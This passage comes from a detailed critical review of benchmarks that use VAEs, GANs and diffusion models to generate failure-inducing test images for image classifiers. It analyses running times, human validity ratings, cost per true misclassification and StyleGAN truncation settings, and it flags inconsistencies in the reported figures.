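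The VAE needed the fewest rounds on ImageNet, averaging 1.4 for teddy bears at the high step. The quality of its seeds is a more likely reason than the smoother latent space that Maryam and colleagues credit, in which a change to the vector tends to have a direct effect on the image. The classifier had already failed on 86 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears before the search began, and the other 14 were probably close to failing too. If smoothness were the main reason, the VAE should also have been fast on MNIST, where it took more than twice as many rounds as the diffusion model. The paper does not give the starting fitness of each seed, which would settle the question.

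### Training and running time

The benchmark limits the number of rounds, which favours slow generators, because a round takes much longer with some models than with others. Maryam and colleagues trained the models on a machine with one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card and reported these times:

| Dataset | VAE, training | GAN, training | Diffusion, training | VAE, per image | GAN, per image | Diffusion, per image |
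|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 min | 9 min | 6.8 h | 0.27 ms | 0.70 ms | 961 ms |
| SVHN | 1.6 h | 1.4 h | 9.5 h | 4.07 ms | 1.75 ms | 1,213 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 h | 7.5 h | 6.0 h | 2.51 ms | 1.73 ms | 1,903 ms |
| ImageNet | 42 h | 15 days | 30 min | 11.92 ms | 20.68 ms | 1,946 ms |

A VAE or GAN generates an image in one pass through its network, while a diffusion model makes many denoising passes. The diffusion model's latent vector is the same size for every dataset, so smaller images save it little time. In their conference slides, Maryam and colleagues put the diffusion model's running time at ten times the VAE's, but in their own measurements it was 163 times the VAE's on ImageNet and more than 3,500 times on MNIST.

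The slides also describe diffusion models as up to ten times more efficient on ImageNet and SVHN. If this refers to rounds, the table does not support it. The diffusion model's largest advantage on these datasets is about fourfold, over the GAN, and the VAE needed fewer rounds than the diffusion model on ImageNet.

Multiplying the average number of rounds by 25 images per round and by the time per image gives a rough generation time for each seed. At the high step on CIFAR-10, generating the images for one search takes a little over a second with the VAE or the GAN and about 11 minutes with the diffusion model. At the low step, generating the images for all the usable CIFAR-10 seeds takes about five minutes with the VAE, seven with the GAN and four days with the diffusion model. These estimates leave out the classifier's running time, which would narrow the ratios between the generators.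 Generating many images at once could also change the ratios.

Comparing the models over equal time would therefore give very different results from comparing them over equal rounds. In the time the diffusion model takes to search from one MNIST seed at the high step, the VAE could generate the images for about 1,500 searches, and nearly all of those searches should end in a failure. The VAE's low seed count on ImageNet is also less of a handicap than it looks, because encoding another photograph takes milliseconds. A tester with enough teddy bear photographs could try 700 and expect about 98 usable seeds. The number of extra failures that are true misclassifications would depend on the human ratings.

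The diffusion model's 30 minutes of training on ImageNet covered only the adjustment of an existing model, for two of the 1,000 classes. If every class needed its own half-hour, the full set would take about 21 days, longer than the GAN's 15. A tester can avoid most of the training for either model by downloading one that someone else has trained, but a company with its own kind of image, such as X-rays or pictures of machine parts, would have to do at least some training.

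### What the benchmark did not hold equal

Using the same search for every generator removes the largest problem in the earlier comparisons. Several differences remain, and some directly affect the failure counts.

The VAE starts from real test images, while the GAN and the diffusion model start from random vectors. Real images include odd handwriting and unusual photographs, whereas images generated from random vectors may be more typical of their class. The VAE has no label input, so if it started from random vectors, the expected class of each image would be unknown. A conditional VAE, which takes the label as an extra input, would have allowed all three generators to start from random vectors.

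The VAE can also produce failures more easily because it takes no label as input. Its latent vector has to encode which digit the image shows, so a mutation can turn a 9 into a 4, which the program counts as a failure. The GAN's fixed label and the diffusion model's prompt do not guarantee a 9, but both should make such changes less likely.

A further problem affects only the diffusion model, whose guidance scale was 3.5 for the seeds but 1.4 for the mutated images. The same latent vector can give a different image at each setting, so the image may have changed before any mutation was applied. It may also have started closer to another class, because the prompt has less influence at the lower scale. This could account for some of the diffusion model's quick failures. Regenerating each unmutated seed at 1.4 and classifying it again would show how many, but the paper reports no such check.

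The models also learned from different data. To make the comparison fair, Maryam and colleagues trained the VAEs and GANs on the classifier's own training set. They lacked the resources to do this for diffusion, so they started from Stable Diffusion v1.5, which had already been trained on other images. They fine-tuned it for five passes through each dataset with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned it separately for teddy bears and for pizza. The diffusion model therefore had the benefit of earlier training and a specialised version for each class, while the VAE and the GAN had to learn ImageNet as a whole.

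The architectures also change between datasets. The GAN for the three small datasets is a fairly simple convolutional network, but the one for ImageNet is BigGAN, the larger model that Dunn and colleagues used. The rise from 69 usable seeds on CIFAR-10 to 85 and 99 on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of how well GANs handle complexity, and Maryam and colleagues credit BigGAN for it. The ImageNet VAE is based on code from a public notebook on Kaggle, a website for data scientists. Kang and colleagues had already found that a much deeper VAE kept far more ImageNet pictures recognisable, so the count of 14 teddy bears may reflect this particular VAE more than VAEs in general.

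Even the perturbation steps are only nominally equal. Each step is a fixed fraction of the model's latent range, so a few extreme values can widen that range and enlarge the step for every number in the vector. Dunn and colleagues avoided this in Feature Perturbations by scaling each change to the normal spread of the neuron it affected. The benchmark also does not measure how much the images change per step. The MNIST diffusion model may need fewer rounds simply because each step changes its images more.

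Finally, the study used one trained model for each combination of generator and task. Its statistical tests cover variation between seeds but not between training runs, so a second GAN trained on the same digits might have given different results. Settings within one family can also matter. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) found different fault detection rates for two ways of restricting the latent vectors of style-based GANs.

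The benchmark therefore compares complete packages, each with its own model, training data, seeds and settings, which is still useful to a tester choosing between them. The MNIST results are the study's best evidence about VAEs and GANs in general, because both models were small, trained on the same digits in under ten minutes and had 99 usable seeds. They found almost equal numbers of failures, 99 and 96 at the high step and four and eight at the low step. The VAE needed fewer rounds at the high step, but the missing label input could be the reason.

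### GIFTbench

The benchmark's software is now available as a tool with a web interface. *GIFTbench* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user picks a dataset, a generator and a classifier, sets the search parameters with sliders, and starts the run without writing code. The tool comes in a Docker container, which includes the other software it needs, and requires an NVIDIA graphics card. It downloads the trained generators on the first run, so users do not have to repeat the 15 days of training for the ImageNet GAN.

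GIFTbench includes the benchmark's datasets, classifiers and default settings (25 candidates, 250 rounds and a choice between the low and high steps), so other researchers can repeat the failure counts and vary the search. For example, they could raise the number of rounds at the low step to see whether the VAE and the GAN catch up on MNIST. They can also upload their own classifier as a single file if it accepts images in the same format as the chosen dataset. After a run, the tool shows the original and altered images side by side, with the expected and predicted labels, the failure rate and the average number of rounds.

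In a demonstration, Maryam and colleagues ran each of the three generators on ten pizza seeds at the low step. The GAN had the highest failure rate, at nine out of ten. In the full benchmark, it had the lowest rate on this task, at 88 per cent of its usable seeds. These results need not conflict, because the ranking depends on whether the rate includes seeds that the classifier got wrong at the start. As a share of all 100 attempts in the benchmark, the GAN's rate is the highest at 87 per cent, compared with 71 for the diffusion model and 25 for the VAE. Maryam and colleagues acknowledge that ten seeds are too few to show a reliable difference.

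The demonstration also produced four images of pizza that the classifier labelled as trifle. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it confuses pizzas seen from above with desserts made of cream and red berries. A developer could act on this pattern, perhaps by adding more pizzas photographed from above to the training data. But four selected images don't show how often the classifier makes this mistake with real photographs, which a developer would need to know first.

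In the GIFTbench paper, Maryam and colleagues repeat the claim that diffusion models are up to ten times slower than the alternatives. But in their own timing table, even the smallest gap, between the diffusion model and BigGAN on ImageNet, is a factor of 94.

GIFTbench does not reproduce the human evaluation in the study. It counts every change of label as a failure, and Maryam and colleagues warn users that some images may be invalid or no longer show the seed's class. They suggest automated validators as an aid, although the validators in Riccio and Tonella's study accepted every generated image that both raters had rejected. GIFTbench also supports only image classification, and using a new dataset requires training new generators and changing the source code.

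## The 2025 benchmark: what human raters accepted

The benchmark's search program reported 1,819 failures across the five tasks and both perturbation steps. Raters confirmed 634 of them, or 35 per cent, as true misclassifications. In the other images, either at least one rater saw nothing from the classifier's domain, or the raters no longer saw the seed's class.

### How people rated the images

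Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using the same approval threshold and kind of attention check as the 2023 study. Two people answered each of 182 surveys. If every failure went into a survey, each survey contained about ten images, and the raters made about 3,640 judgements.

For both digit datasets and CIFAR-10, raters picked one of the ten classes or answered that the image belonged to none of them. For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella had offered four answers in 2023, one of which was the predicted class. Maryam and colleagues replaced that answer with the eight classes that their classifier predicted most often in the task, which made eleven answers. The longer list makes the answer "pizza" stronger evidence that the image has kept its label.

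The ImageNet question also made it easier for an image to count as valid. Raters could choose "another real-world object", so presumably any recognisable object counted as valid. CIFAR-10 raters had no such option. If a picture of a truck had turned into something like a chair, they had to choose one of the ten classes or answer that it was not a real-world object. The answer options, as well as the generators, therefore contributed to the high validity rates on ImageNet.

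Maryam and colleagues write that they excluded images on which the two raters disagreed about validity, but their percentages still include these images in the total. On MNIST at the high step, for example, the VAE produced 99 failures and both raters accepted 73, which gives the published validity rate of 73.74 per cent. The other 26 images include any on which the raters disagreed. If they had disagreed on 13 of the 26, the 2023 method would have removed those 13 from the total and given a rate of 73 out of 86, or 85 per cent. Maryam and colleagues do not publish the number of disagreements, so readers cannot convert one rate into the other.

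Nobody rated the seeds. The classifier had to label each seed correctly, but a classifier can correctly label an image that people can't recognise. Some of the images that raters rejected may have been unrecognisable before the search changed them.

### True misclassifications per 100 seeds

Each generator had 100 attempts to make a seed for each task, so the counts of true misclassifications are also rates per 100 seeds.

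| Task | VAE, high step | GAN, high step | Diffusion, high step | VAE, low step | GAN, low step | Diffusion, low step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 | 42 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| SVHN | 8 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 | 5 | 4 | 29 |
| Teddy bear | 9 | 23 | 46 | 9 | 23 | 39 |
| Pizza | 15 | 44 | 63 | 21 | 36 | 65 |

At the high step, the GAN produced the most true misclassifications on the digit datasets, and the diffusion model produced the most on the other three tasks. The diffusion model had the most failures on SVHN before human review, with 95, but raters confirmed only four of them.

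Maryam and colleagues ran Fisher's exact test on the validity and label preservation percentages separately. The same test on the combined counts indicates how far chance could explain the high-step ranking. On MNIST, the VAE and the GAN both did clearly better than the diffusion model, but the difference between 42 and 36 could easily be due to chance. On SVHN, the GAN's lead over the diffusion model has a p-value of about 0.014, and its lead over the VAE is not significant. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the VAE and the GAN are level. On both ImageNet tasks, all three generators differ significantly from one another.

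Fifteen comparisons at a 0.05 threshold can produce false positives. A strict correction divides the threshold by 15, after which three differences are no longer significant: GAN over diffusion on SVHN, GAN over VAE on teddy bears, and diffusion over GAN on pizza. The diffusion model's leads on CIFAR-10 and teddy bears remain significant, as does its poor result on MNIST.

Maryam and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model struggles with simple datasets because small, uniform images keep it from using its full capacity. On MNIST, the raters accepted only 35 of its 87 high-step failures as digits. The low-step results on SVHN do not fit this explanation, since the diffusion model produced 15 true misclassifications, more than the VAE and the GAN together. Its weakness on SVHN seems to depend at least as much on the search settings as on the simplicity of the images.

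The GAN receives a label as input, but its images often did not keep that label. For teddy bears at the high step, raters accepted 71 of the GAN's 85 failures as real objects but saw a teddy bear in only 23 of them. The VAE has no label input, yet nine of its 14 valid images were teddy bears. The comparison is uneven because the GAN's searches lasted 26 rounds on average and the VAE's lasted 1.4, so the VAE's objects had much less time to change. On MNIST, where both models had 99 usable seeds, the GAN kept 63 per cent of its labels and the VAE 49 per cent, a difference that Maryam and colleagues did not find significant.

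These counts measure how many usable images each generator made, not how diverse those images were or how many faults they would help a developer find. If most of the diffusion model's 63 pizza images exposed the same confusion with one other class, the GAN's 44 could reveal more separate weaknesses.

### When a perfect percentage means 14 images

For teddy bears at the high step, the VAE matched or beat the other generators' percentages at every stage after the seeds. All its usable seeds led to failures, raters accepted every failure as valid, and 64 per cent of the valid images kept their label. The same rates for the diffusion model were 100, 94 and 56 per cent. The diffusion model still produced five times as many true misclassifications, because the VAE started with only 14 usable seeds.

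Multiplying the rates in order shows the effect:

$$\text{true misclassifications} = \text{attempts} \times \text{usable} \times \text{failing} \times \text{valid} \times \text{label kept}.$$

This gives $100 \times 0.14 \times 1.00 \times 1.00 \times 0.643 = 9$ for the VAE and $100 \times 0.87 \times 1.00 \times 0.943 \times 0.561 = 46$ for the diffusion model. The VAE's 86 lost attempts lower only its first rate, 0.14.

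In the smallest case, MNIST at the low step, the VAE's label preservation rate of 100 per cent is based on two valid images, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 16 to 100 per cent.

A tester with more photographs to encode can make up for the low count. At the same rates, 500 photographs of teddy bears would give about 45 true misclassifications. The benchmark may also undercount the VAE's true misclassifications, because nobody showed raters the 86 discarded copies. If people could still see a teddy bear in some of them, those copies were true misclassifications before any search began.

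### Do larger steps harm the images?

Maryam and colleagues conclude that the high step speeds up the search without compromising validity or label preservation. The table gives both rates at each step.

| Task | Generator | Valid, low | Valid, high | Label kept, low | Label kept, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 50% | 74% | 100% | 49% |
| | GAN | 75% | 70% | 83% | 63% |
| | Diffusion | 45% | 40% | 30% | 34% |
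| SVHN | VAE | 52% | 39% | 41% | 31% |
| | GAN | 31% | 36% | 45% | 50% |
| | Diffusion | 39% | 23% | 58% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 53% | 31% | 29% | 33% |
| | GAN | 46% | 32% | 19% | 23% |
| | Diffusion | 60% | 62% | 62% | 69% |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 79% | 100% | 82% | 64% |
| | GAN | 74% | 84% | 37% | 32% |
| | Diffusion | 92% | 94% | 49% | 56% |
| Pizza | VAE | 92% | 80% | 91% | 75% |
| | GAN | 89% | 87% | 47% | 51% |
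| | Diffusion | 99% | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Moving from the low to the high step lowered validity in eight of the 15 combinations and raised it in seven. Label preservation split the same way. This is roughly the split to expect if step size had no general effect, and it supports the paper's more cautious statement elsewhere that there was no clear evidence of harm across all the models.

The diffusion model on SVHN is a clear exception. At the high step, its validity rate fell from 39 to 23 per cent and its label preservation rate from 58 to 18 per cent (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.04 and 0.008). The high step also produced failures from 29 seeds that had not failed at the low step, and those seeds may have been harder to alter without ruining the image. They can't explain the result, though, because the number of true misclassifications fell as well as the rates. From the same 95 usable seeds, the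 low step gave 66 failures and 15 true misclassifications, while the high step gave 95 failures and only four true misclassifications, so a tester who looked only at the failure count would have chosen the worse setting.

Three combinations allow a cleaner comparison because every usable seed led to a failure at both steps. For teddy bears, the VAE produced nine true misclassifications at each step and the GAN produced 23 at each. For pizza, the VAE's count fell from 21 to 15 out of 25 seeds, which could be due to chance.

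The teddy bear results also show why validity alone is a poor test of the claim. Maryam and colleagues point out that the high step increased the number and percentage of valid teddy bear images for all three generators. For the GAN, valid images rose from 63 to 71, but the number that still showed a teddy bear stayed at 23.

Maryam and colleagues offer two explanations for why larger steps did little harm: clamping, and the label or prompt that guides the GAN and the diffusion model. If the second is right, the VAE, which has neither label nor prompt, should preserve labels less often at the high step than at the low one. It did so in four of the five tasks, though the low-step figure for MNIST comes from only two images. The SVHN diffusion results count against this explanation, because they show the largest well-supported drop in the study despite the prompt.

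The main benefit of the high step is that it finds more failures. On MNIST, it raised the number of true misclassifications from 2 to 36 for the VAE and from 5 to 42 for the GAN, even though a smaller share of each generator's inputs kept their labels. In the GIFTbench paper, Maryam and colleagues repeat the claim that larger changes do not compromise validity, but they add no new human ratings. A GIFTbench user testing house numbers with the diffusion model would do better to start with the low step.

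### Multiples that do not match the counts

Several comparisons in the text of the 2025 paper differ from its results table. The largest error is for CIFAR-10 at the high step, where Maryam and colleagues write that the diffusion model preserved up to "32×" more labels than the GAN. The table lists 37 preserved labels for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, a difference of 32, or 7.4 times as many.

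The GAN's "7×" advantage on the digit datasets also appears to be a difference misreported as a ratio. On SVHN at the high step, the GAN made 15 true misclassifications and the VAE made eight, a difference of seven images. The GAN's largest ratio at that step is 3.75 (15 to 4), over the diffusion model on the same dataset.

Maryam and colleagues understate the diffusion model's advantage in their introduction, where they say it generated up to 80 per cent more valid, label-preserving images on complex tasks. This matches the result for pizza at the low step, where the diffusion model made 65 and the GAN 36, or 81 per cent more. But 80 per cent can't be the maximum, because the result on CIFAR-10 was 37 against 5, or 640 per cent more.

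Unlike some of the other multiples, the claim that the diffusion model made nearly six times as many valid teddy bear failures as the VAE matches the counts, which were 82 and 14 at the high step.

Other statements leave out details that readers need to interpret them. For example, Maryam and colleagues write that nearly half of the valid pizza images lost their label. This is true of the GAN's images, of which 53 per cent lost their label at the low step and 49 per cent at the high step, but the figures for the diffusion model were only 7 and 14 per cent.

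In their conference slides, Maryam and colleagues state that at most 15 per cent of SVHN misclassifications are valid and preserve their label, but the 15 is a count per 100 seeds. The best result as a share of misclassifications is 15 out of 66, or 23 per cent, from the diffusion model at the low step. The slides also have a chart headed "ImageNet" that shows only the teddy bear results and omits the pizza results, where the GAN came closer to the diffusion model.

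These errors do not change the ranking, but they matter to anyone deciding whether to use a diffusion model, because a 32-fold advantage would justify a much longer running time than a 7.4-fold one.

### The cost of one true misclassification

Testers pay for failures twice, first in computing time to generate the images and then in human time to check them. The benchmark's figures allow an estimate of both. If $S$ is the number of usable seeds, $R$ the average number of rounds, $t$ the time to generate one image and $T$ the number of true misclassifications, the generation time for each true misclassification is

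$$\frac{S \times R \times 25 \times t}{T},$$

since every round draws 25 images. The number of images that people must check for each true misclassification is the number of failures divided by $T$.

For the diffusion model on CIFAR-10 at the high step, the calculation is

$$\frac{87 \times 14.18 \times 25 \times 1.903\ \text{s}}{37} \approx 1{,}586\ \text{s},$$

or about 26 minutes. For the GAN it is

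$$\frac{69 \times 25.78 \times 25 \times 0.00173\ \text{s}}{5} \approx 15\ \text{s}.$$

The diffusion model takes about 100 times as long as the GAN. But people have to check an average of only about 2.4 of its images (87 / 37) to find one true misclassification, compared with 13.8 of the GAN's (69 / 5).

To get 37 true misclassifications with the diffusion model, a tester needs about 16 hours of generation, and people have to check 87 images. With the GAN, generation takes less than ten minutes, but the tester has to attempt 740 seeds, and people have to check about 510 images.

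The diffusion model therefore costs an extra 1,571 seconds of generation for each true misclassification and saves the checking of 11.4 images. Dividing the first number by the second gives the break-even point:

$$\frac{1{,}586 - 15}{13.8 - 2.35} \approx 137\ \text{seconds of GPU time per image}.$$

The GAN is cheaper than the diffusion model unless having an image checked costs more than 137 seconds of time on a GPU, the graphics processor that runs the model.

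For illustration, suppose raters earn 12 dollars an hour and take seven seconds per image, about as long as raters in Sinvad's human study took over a digit. Two ratings then cost 4.7 cents, and the diffusion model is cheaper if GPU time costs less than about 1.20 dollars an hour. If the images were X-rays that each took a specialist a minute to read, diffusion would still be cheaper at much higher GPU prices.

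The estimate assumes that the program generates images one at a time, at the published average speed. Generating many at once usually takes less time per image, and if it made both models ten times faster, the break-even point would fall to about 14 seconds. The estimate leaves out training, seed generation and the time the classifier takes. It also assumes that the program follows the published algorithm and regenerates all 25 images every round, including those of the ten survivors, whose scores it already has. Storing those scores would cut generation by more than a third and lower the break-even point to about 86 seconds.

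The GAN's five true misclassifications are a larger source of uncertainty. A 95 per cent confidence interval for five out of 69 is about 2.4 to 16 per cent. At the lower end, people would have to check 42 GAN images to find one true misclassification, and the break-even point would be about 40 seconds. At the upper end, they would have to check six, and the break-even point would be about 400 seconds.

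The same calculation for every task at the high step gives these costs per true misclassification:

| Task | VAE: time | VAE: images to check | GAN: time | GAN: images to check | Diffusion: time | Diffusion: images to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 s | 2.8 | 4.4 s | 2.3 | 78 min | 7.3 |
| SVHN | 23 s | 8.3 | 10 s | 5.5 | 2.6 h | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 s | 9.8 | 15 s | 13.8 | 26 min | 2.4 |
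| Teddy bear | 0.6 s | 1.6 | 50 s | 3.7 | 10 min | 1.9 |
| Pizza | 1.3 s | 1.7 | 56 s | 2.3 | 12 min | 1.2 |

On MNIST and SVHN, the diffusion model takes longer and gives people more images to check, so it isn't justified at this step, however highly human time is valued. On ImageNet, it requires less checking than the GAN, but the saving is smaller than on CIFAR-10 because more of the GAN's images are usable. The break-even points are about 310 seconds per image for teddy bears and 600 for pizza.

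Although the VAE made the fewest true misclassifications per 100 seeds on ImageNet, it looks surprisingly good for a tester with plenty of photographs. It is by far the fastest generator on both tasks, and on teddy bears it also leaves the fewest images to check. These figures come from only nine teddy bears and 15 pizzas, and the images may be less useful than the VAE's speed suggests. The classifier had already failed on most of the VAE's copies before any search, so many of these failures may show only that it has trouble with poor copies of photographs. A tester could learn that more easily by blurring the originals.

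## How one setting changes the results of a single GAN

Maryam and colleagues tried two perturbation steps but otherwise used one configuration per generator, so their benchmark doesn't measure how much other settings would change a generator's score. Merabishvili and colleagues measured this for one type of GAN in a study for the DeepTest workshop in April 2026. They kept the trained generators fixed and varied truncation, a setting that makes generated images more typical and less varied.

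### How truncation works

The generators were StyleGAN2 models, a later version of the StyleGAN design introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018). An ordinary GAN feeds its random vector $z$ into the generator's first layer, whereas StyleGAN first uses a separate network to convert $z$ into a second vector, $w$, which controls every layer of the generator. In the conditional version, this network also receives the class label.

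Truncation moves $w$ towards $\bar{w}$, the average of many such vectors:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w}).$$

The number $\psi$ sets how much of each vector's distance from the average remains. Every vector stays the same at $\psi = 1$ and becomes the average at $\psi = 0$. Karras and colleagues found that the average vector produces a sort of average face in a StyleGAN trained on photographs of faces.

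Suppose $w$ has two numbers instead of the usual 512, and the average is (0.20, −0.10). The vector (1.20, −0.90) differs from the average by (1.00, −0.80). With $\psi = 0.6$, the difference shrinks to (0.60, −0.48), and the new vector is (0.80, −0.58). A second vector, (−0.60, 0.50), moves to (−0.28, 0.26). The two vectors were 2.28 apart and are now 1.37 apart, or 0.6 times as far.

Truncation reduces variety because it moves every pair of vectors closer together. It tends to improve quality because vectors far from the average correspond to unusual images, and the generator was trained on few of those.

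The name comes from the BigGAN paper, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), whose method redraws any element of $z$ that exceeds a threshold. According to a footnote in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020), StyleGAN's version compresses all the values towards the mean instead of cutting any off. It therefore also changes values that clamping would leave alone.

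Truncation can also remove the class that the tester requested. In *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs*, Dobler, Hübscher and colleagues (2022) trained a conditional StyleGAN on paintings and used it to generate flowers. As they moved the vectors towards the average for all paintings, the flowers gradually disappeared, because that average belongs to no particular class. Moving the vectors towards the average for flower paintings kept the flowers. Merabishvili and colleagues describe $\bar{w}$ only as a running average, without saying whether it covers one class or all of them.

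### Two ways to reach a failure

The study used MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Its generators came from Mimicry, a testing tool that Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues proposed in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024). Merabishvili and colleagues searched for failures in two ways.

The first is style mixing. The program generates an image of the requested class at a chosen $\psi$ and picks rival classes that the classifier scores highly. It then blends the image's $w$ with the $w$ of a rival in some of the generator's layers. A binary search finds the smallest share of the rival's $w$ that changes the classifier's label. The original and the blended image form a frontier pair, one on each side of the classifier's boundary.

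The second method uses only truncation. It draws an image at $\psi = 1$, lowers $\psi$ in steps, and stops as soon as the label changes. It doesn't require a rival class or a choice of layers.

For style mixing, the researchers tried six fixed values of $\psi$ from 1.0 to 0.5 and an adaptive version that lowers each seed's $\psi$ until the seed passes an automatic screening. They call seeds rescued this way "salvaged."

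### Screening and human checks

The screening first checks that the classifier gives the starting image its expected label, with enough confidence and a large enough lead over the second class. It then compares the images before and after the change, using thresholds of 0.95 on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, and 0.2 on the $\ell_2$ distance.

Merabishvili and colleagues intended this to remove implausible images, but similarity to the starting image does not help if that image was already poor. In one of their examples, the classifier correctly labelled an MNIST image generated at $\psi = 1$, but people rejected the image. Truncation at $\psi = 0.55$ turned it into a digit that people accepted and the classifier got wrong, which is a true misclassification.

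Each setting had a target of 25 frontier pairs. Two annotators judged whether each image that had changed the classifier's label was a valid example of its original class. A "yes" therefore covers both validity and label preservation, so the classifier did misclassify every accepted image.

The annotators did not know which setting or method had produced an image, so they could not favour one. They settled disagreements by discussion, whereas the 2025 benchmark required two independent raters to accept an image. They also knew the intended class, which makes acceptance more likely than when raters choose from ten digits. These differences matter little for comparing settings within the study, but they mean its acceptance rates cannot be compared directly with the benchmark's.

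### More valid images, less variety

The table shows how many of the 25 images the annotators accepted, how diverse the accepted images were, and how many seeds the program used.

| Setting | MNIST: accepted | LPIPS | Seeds | FashionMNIST: accepted | LPIPS | Seeds | CIFAR-10: accepted | LPIPS | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 11 | 0.194 | 504 | 23 | 0.240 | 431 | 13 | 0.424 | 275 |
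| Mixing, ψ = 0.9 | 12 | 0.224 | 518 | 24 | 0.236 | 502 | 13 | 0.404 | 249 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.8 | 16 | 0.215 | 461 | 25 | 0.173 | 718 | 16 | 0.400 | 252 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.7 | 14 | 0.190 | 549 | 25 | 0.203 | 706 | 15 | 0.406 | 249 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 455 | 24 | 0.166 | 392 | 17 | 0.383 | 158 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 448 | 25 | 0.170 | 526 | 16 | 0.338 | 118 |
| Mixing, adaptive | 15 | 0.252 | 161 | 22 | 0.214 | 169 | 13 | 0.421 | 255 |
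| Truncation only | 19 | 0.156 | 499 | 25 | 0.227 | 93 | 16 | 0.386 | 266 |

On MNIST, the accepted share rose from 44 per cent without truncation to 80 per cent at $\psi = 0.6$ (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). This p-value slightly overstates the evidence, because 0.6 was the best of five truncated settings, and a strict correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. A test for a steady trend across all six fixed settings avoids this selection and gives a p-value of about 0.01. The effect on MNIST is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, as the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 36-point gain runs from about 9 to 57 points.

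The results on the other two datasets do not establish an effect. On CIFAR-10, the rise from 13 to 17 accepted images could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.39). A study would need roughly 150 images per setting to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. On FashionMNIST, the annotators accepted 23 of 25 images without truncation, which left almost no room for improvement, and all 25 with it. That difference could also easily be chance (p ≈ 0.49).

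Diversity is the average LPIPS distance between accepted images of the same class. LPIPS suits this purpose better than it suited the 2025 assessment of Sinvad and AdvGAN, which treated closeness to the seed as naturalness. As the formula predicts, diversity was lower at $\psi = 0.6$ than with no truncation, by 22 per cent on MNIST, 31 per cent on FashionMNIST and 10 per cent on CIFAR-10.

The exact amounts are less reliable. On MNIST, diversity was 0.030 higher at $\psi = 0.9$ than without truncation, even though truncation pulls all the vectors closer together. Each MNIST figure comes from at most 20 accepted images, and if these were spread over ten classes, most classes had only one or two images to compare. The rise is therefore probably noise, and it is not much smaller than the reported fall of 0.042 at $\psi = 0.6$.

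### What the adaptive version saved

Adaptive truncation needed 161 seeds to reach its 25 MNIST pairs, compared with 504 without truncation. Of its 15 accepted images, 12 came from salvaged seeds. Merabishvili and colleagues suggest that salvaged seeds tend to lie close to the classifier's boundary, where a small change can cause a failure. Adaptive truncation also produced the most diverse accepted images of any MNIST setting, perhaps because it truncates each seed only as far as necessary.

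The improvement was in finding failures. The annotators accepted 15 of the 25 adaptive images, not significantly more than the 11 they accepted without truncation (p ≈ 0.40). Merabishvili and colleagues describe using fewer seeds as saving human effort, but people checked only the failures. The annotators checked an average of 1.7 adaptive images for each one they accepted, compared with 1.25 images at $\psi = 0.6$.

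The seed count is a poor measure of computing time because the adaptive version can try up to nine values of $\psi$ for each seed. On CIFAR-10, it used 255 seeds, slightly fewer than the 275 used without truncation but more than twice the 118 used at $\psi = 0.5$.

### What the fault rate measures

Merabishvili and colleagues define the fault detection rate as the share of accepted images that the classifier gets wrong. By that definition, every setting should score 100 per cent, because the annotators saw only images that had already changed the label. The published percentages come from a different calculation:

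$$\text{reported fault rate} = \frac{\text{accepted images}}{\text{seeds}}.$$

The rate of true misclassifications per seed was 11 / 504, or 2.18 per cent, for MNIST without truncation. This rate can rise without any improvement in the images. On FashionMNIST, it was 3.48 per cent at $\psi = 0.8$ and 6.12 per cent at $\psi = 0.6$, although the annotators accepted 25 images at the first setting and 24 at the second.

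Merabishvili and colleagues' main claim, stated in the abstract, is that mixing has a higher fault detection rate than truncation alone and improves both diversity and validity. Later in the paper, however, they conclude that truncation alone is the most efficient way to find faults.

| Reported fault rate | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 2.18% | 5.33% | 4.72% |
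| Mixing, best setting | 9.31% (adaptive) | 13.0% (adaptive) | 13.5% (ψ = 0.5) |
| Truncation only | 3.80% | 26.8% | 6.01% |

The abstract's claim holds for MNIST and CIFAR-10 if truncation alone is compared with the best of the seven mixing settings, but it is wrong for FashionMNIST. On that dataset, truncation alone had about twice the rate of the best mixing setting, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). Truncation alone had a higher rate than mixing without truncation on all three datasets.

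The claim about validity has less support. Truncation alone matched or beat six of the seven mixing settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all seven on FashionMNIST. Truncation's success also suggests that the loss of class Dobler and colleagues observed was not the main reason for the label changes, since the annotators still saw the original class in 60 of the 75 images.

The seed counts are somewhat doubtful. The text gives 42 seeds per accepted image for MNIST without truncation, but 504 divided by 11 is about 46. For the adaptive run on FashionMNIST, the text gives 161 seeds and the table 169. The text also describes 20 seeds per class for the first two datasets, which would be 200 for ten classes, but the table lists as many as 718. The descriptions of the classifiers also conflict. Merabishvili and colleagues describe a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 from earlier work, while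 Weißl and colleagues name WideResNet-50-2 for all their datasets. The acceptance counts do not depend on the number of seeds, so they are safer evidence than the fault rates.

### A setting can matter more than the family

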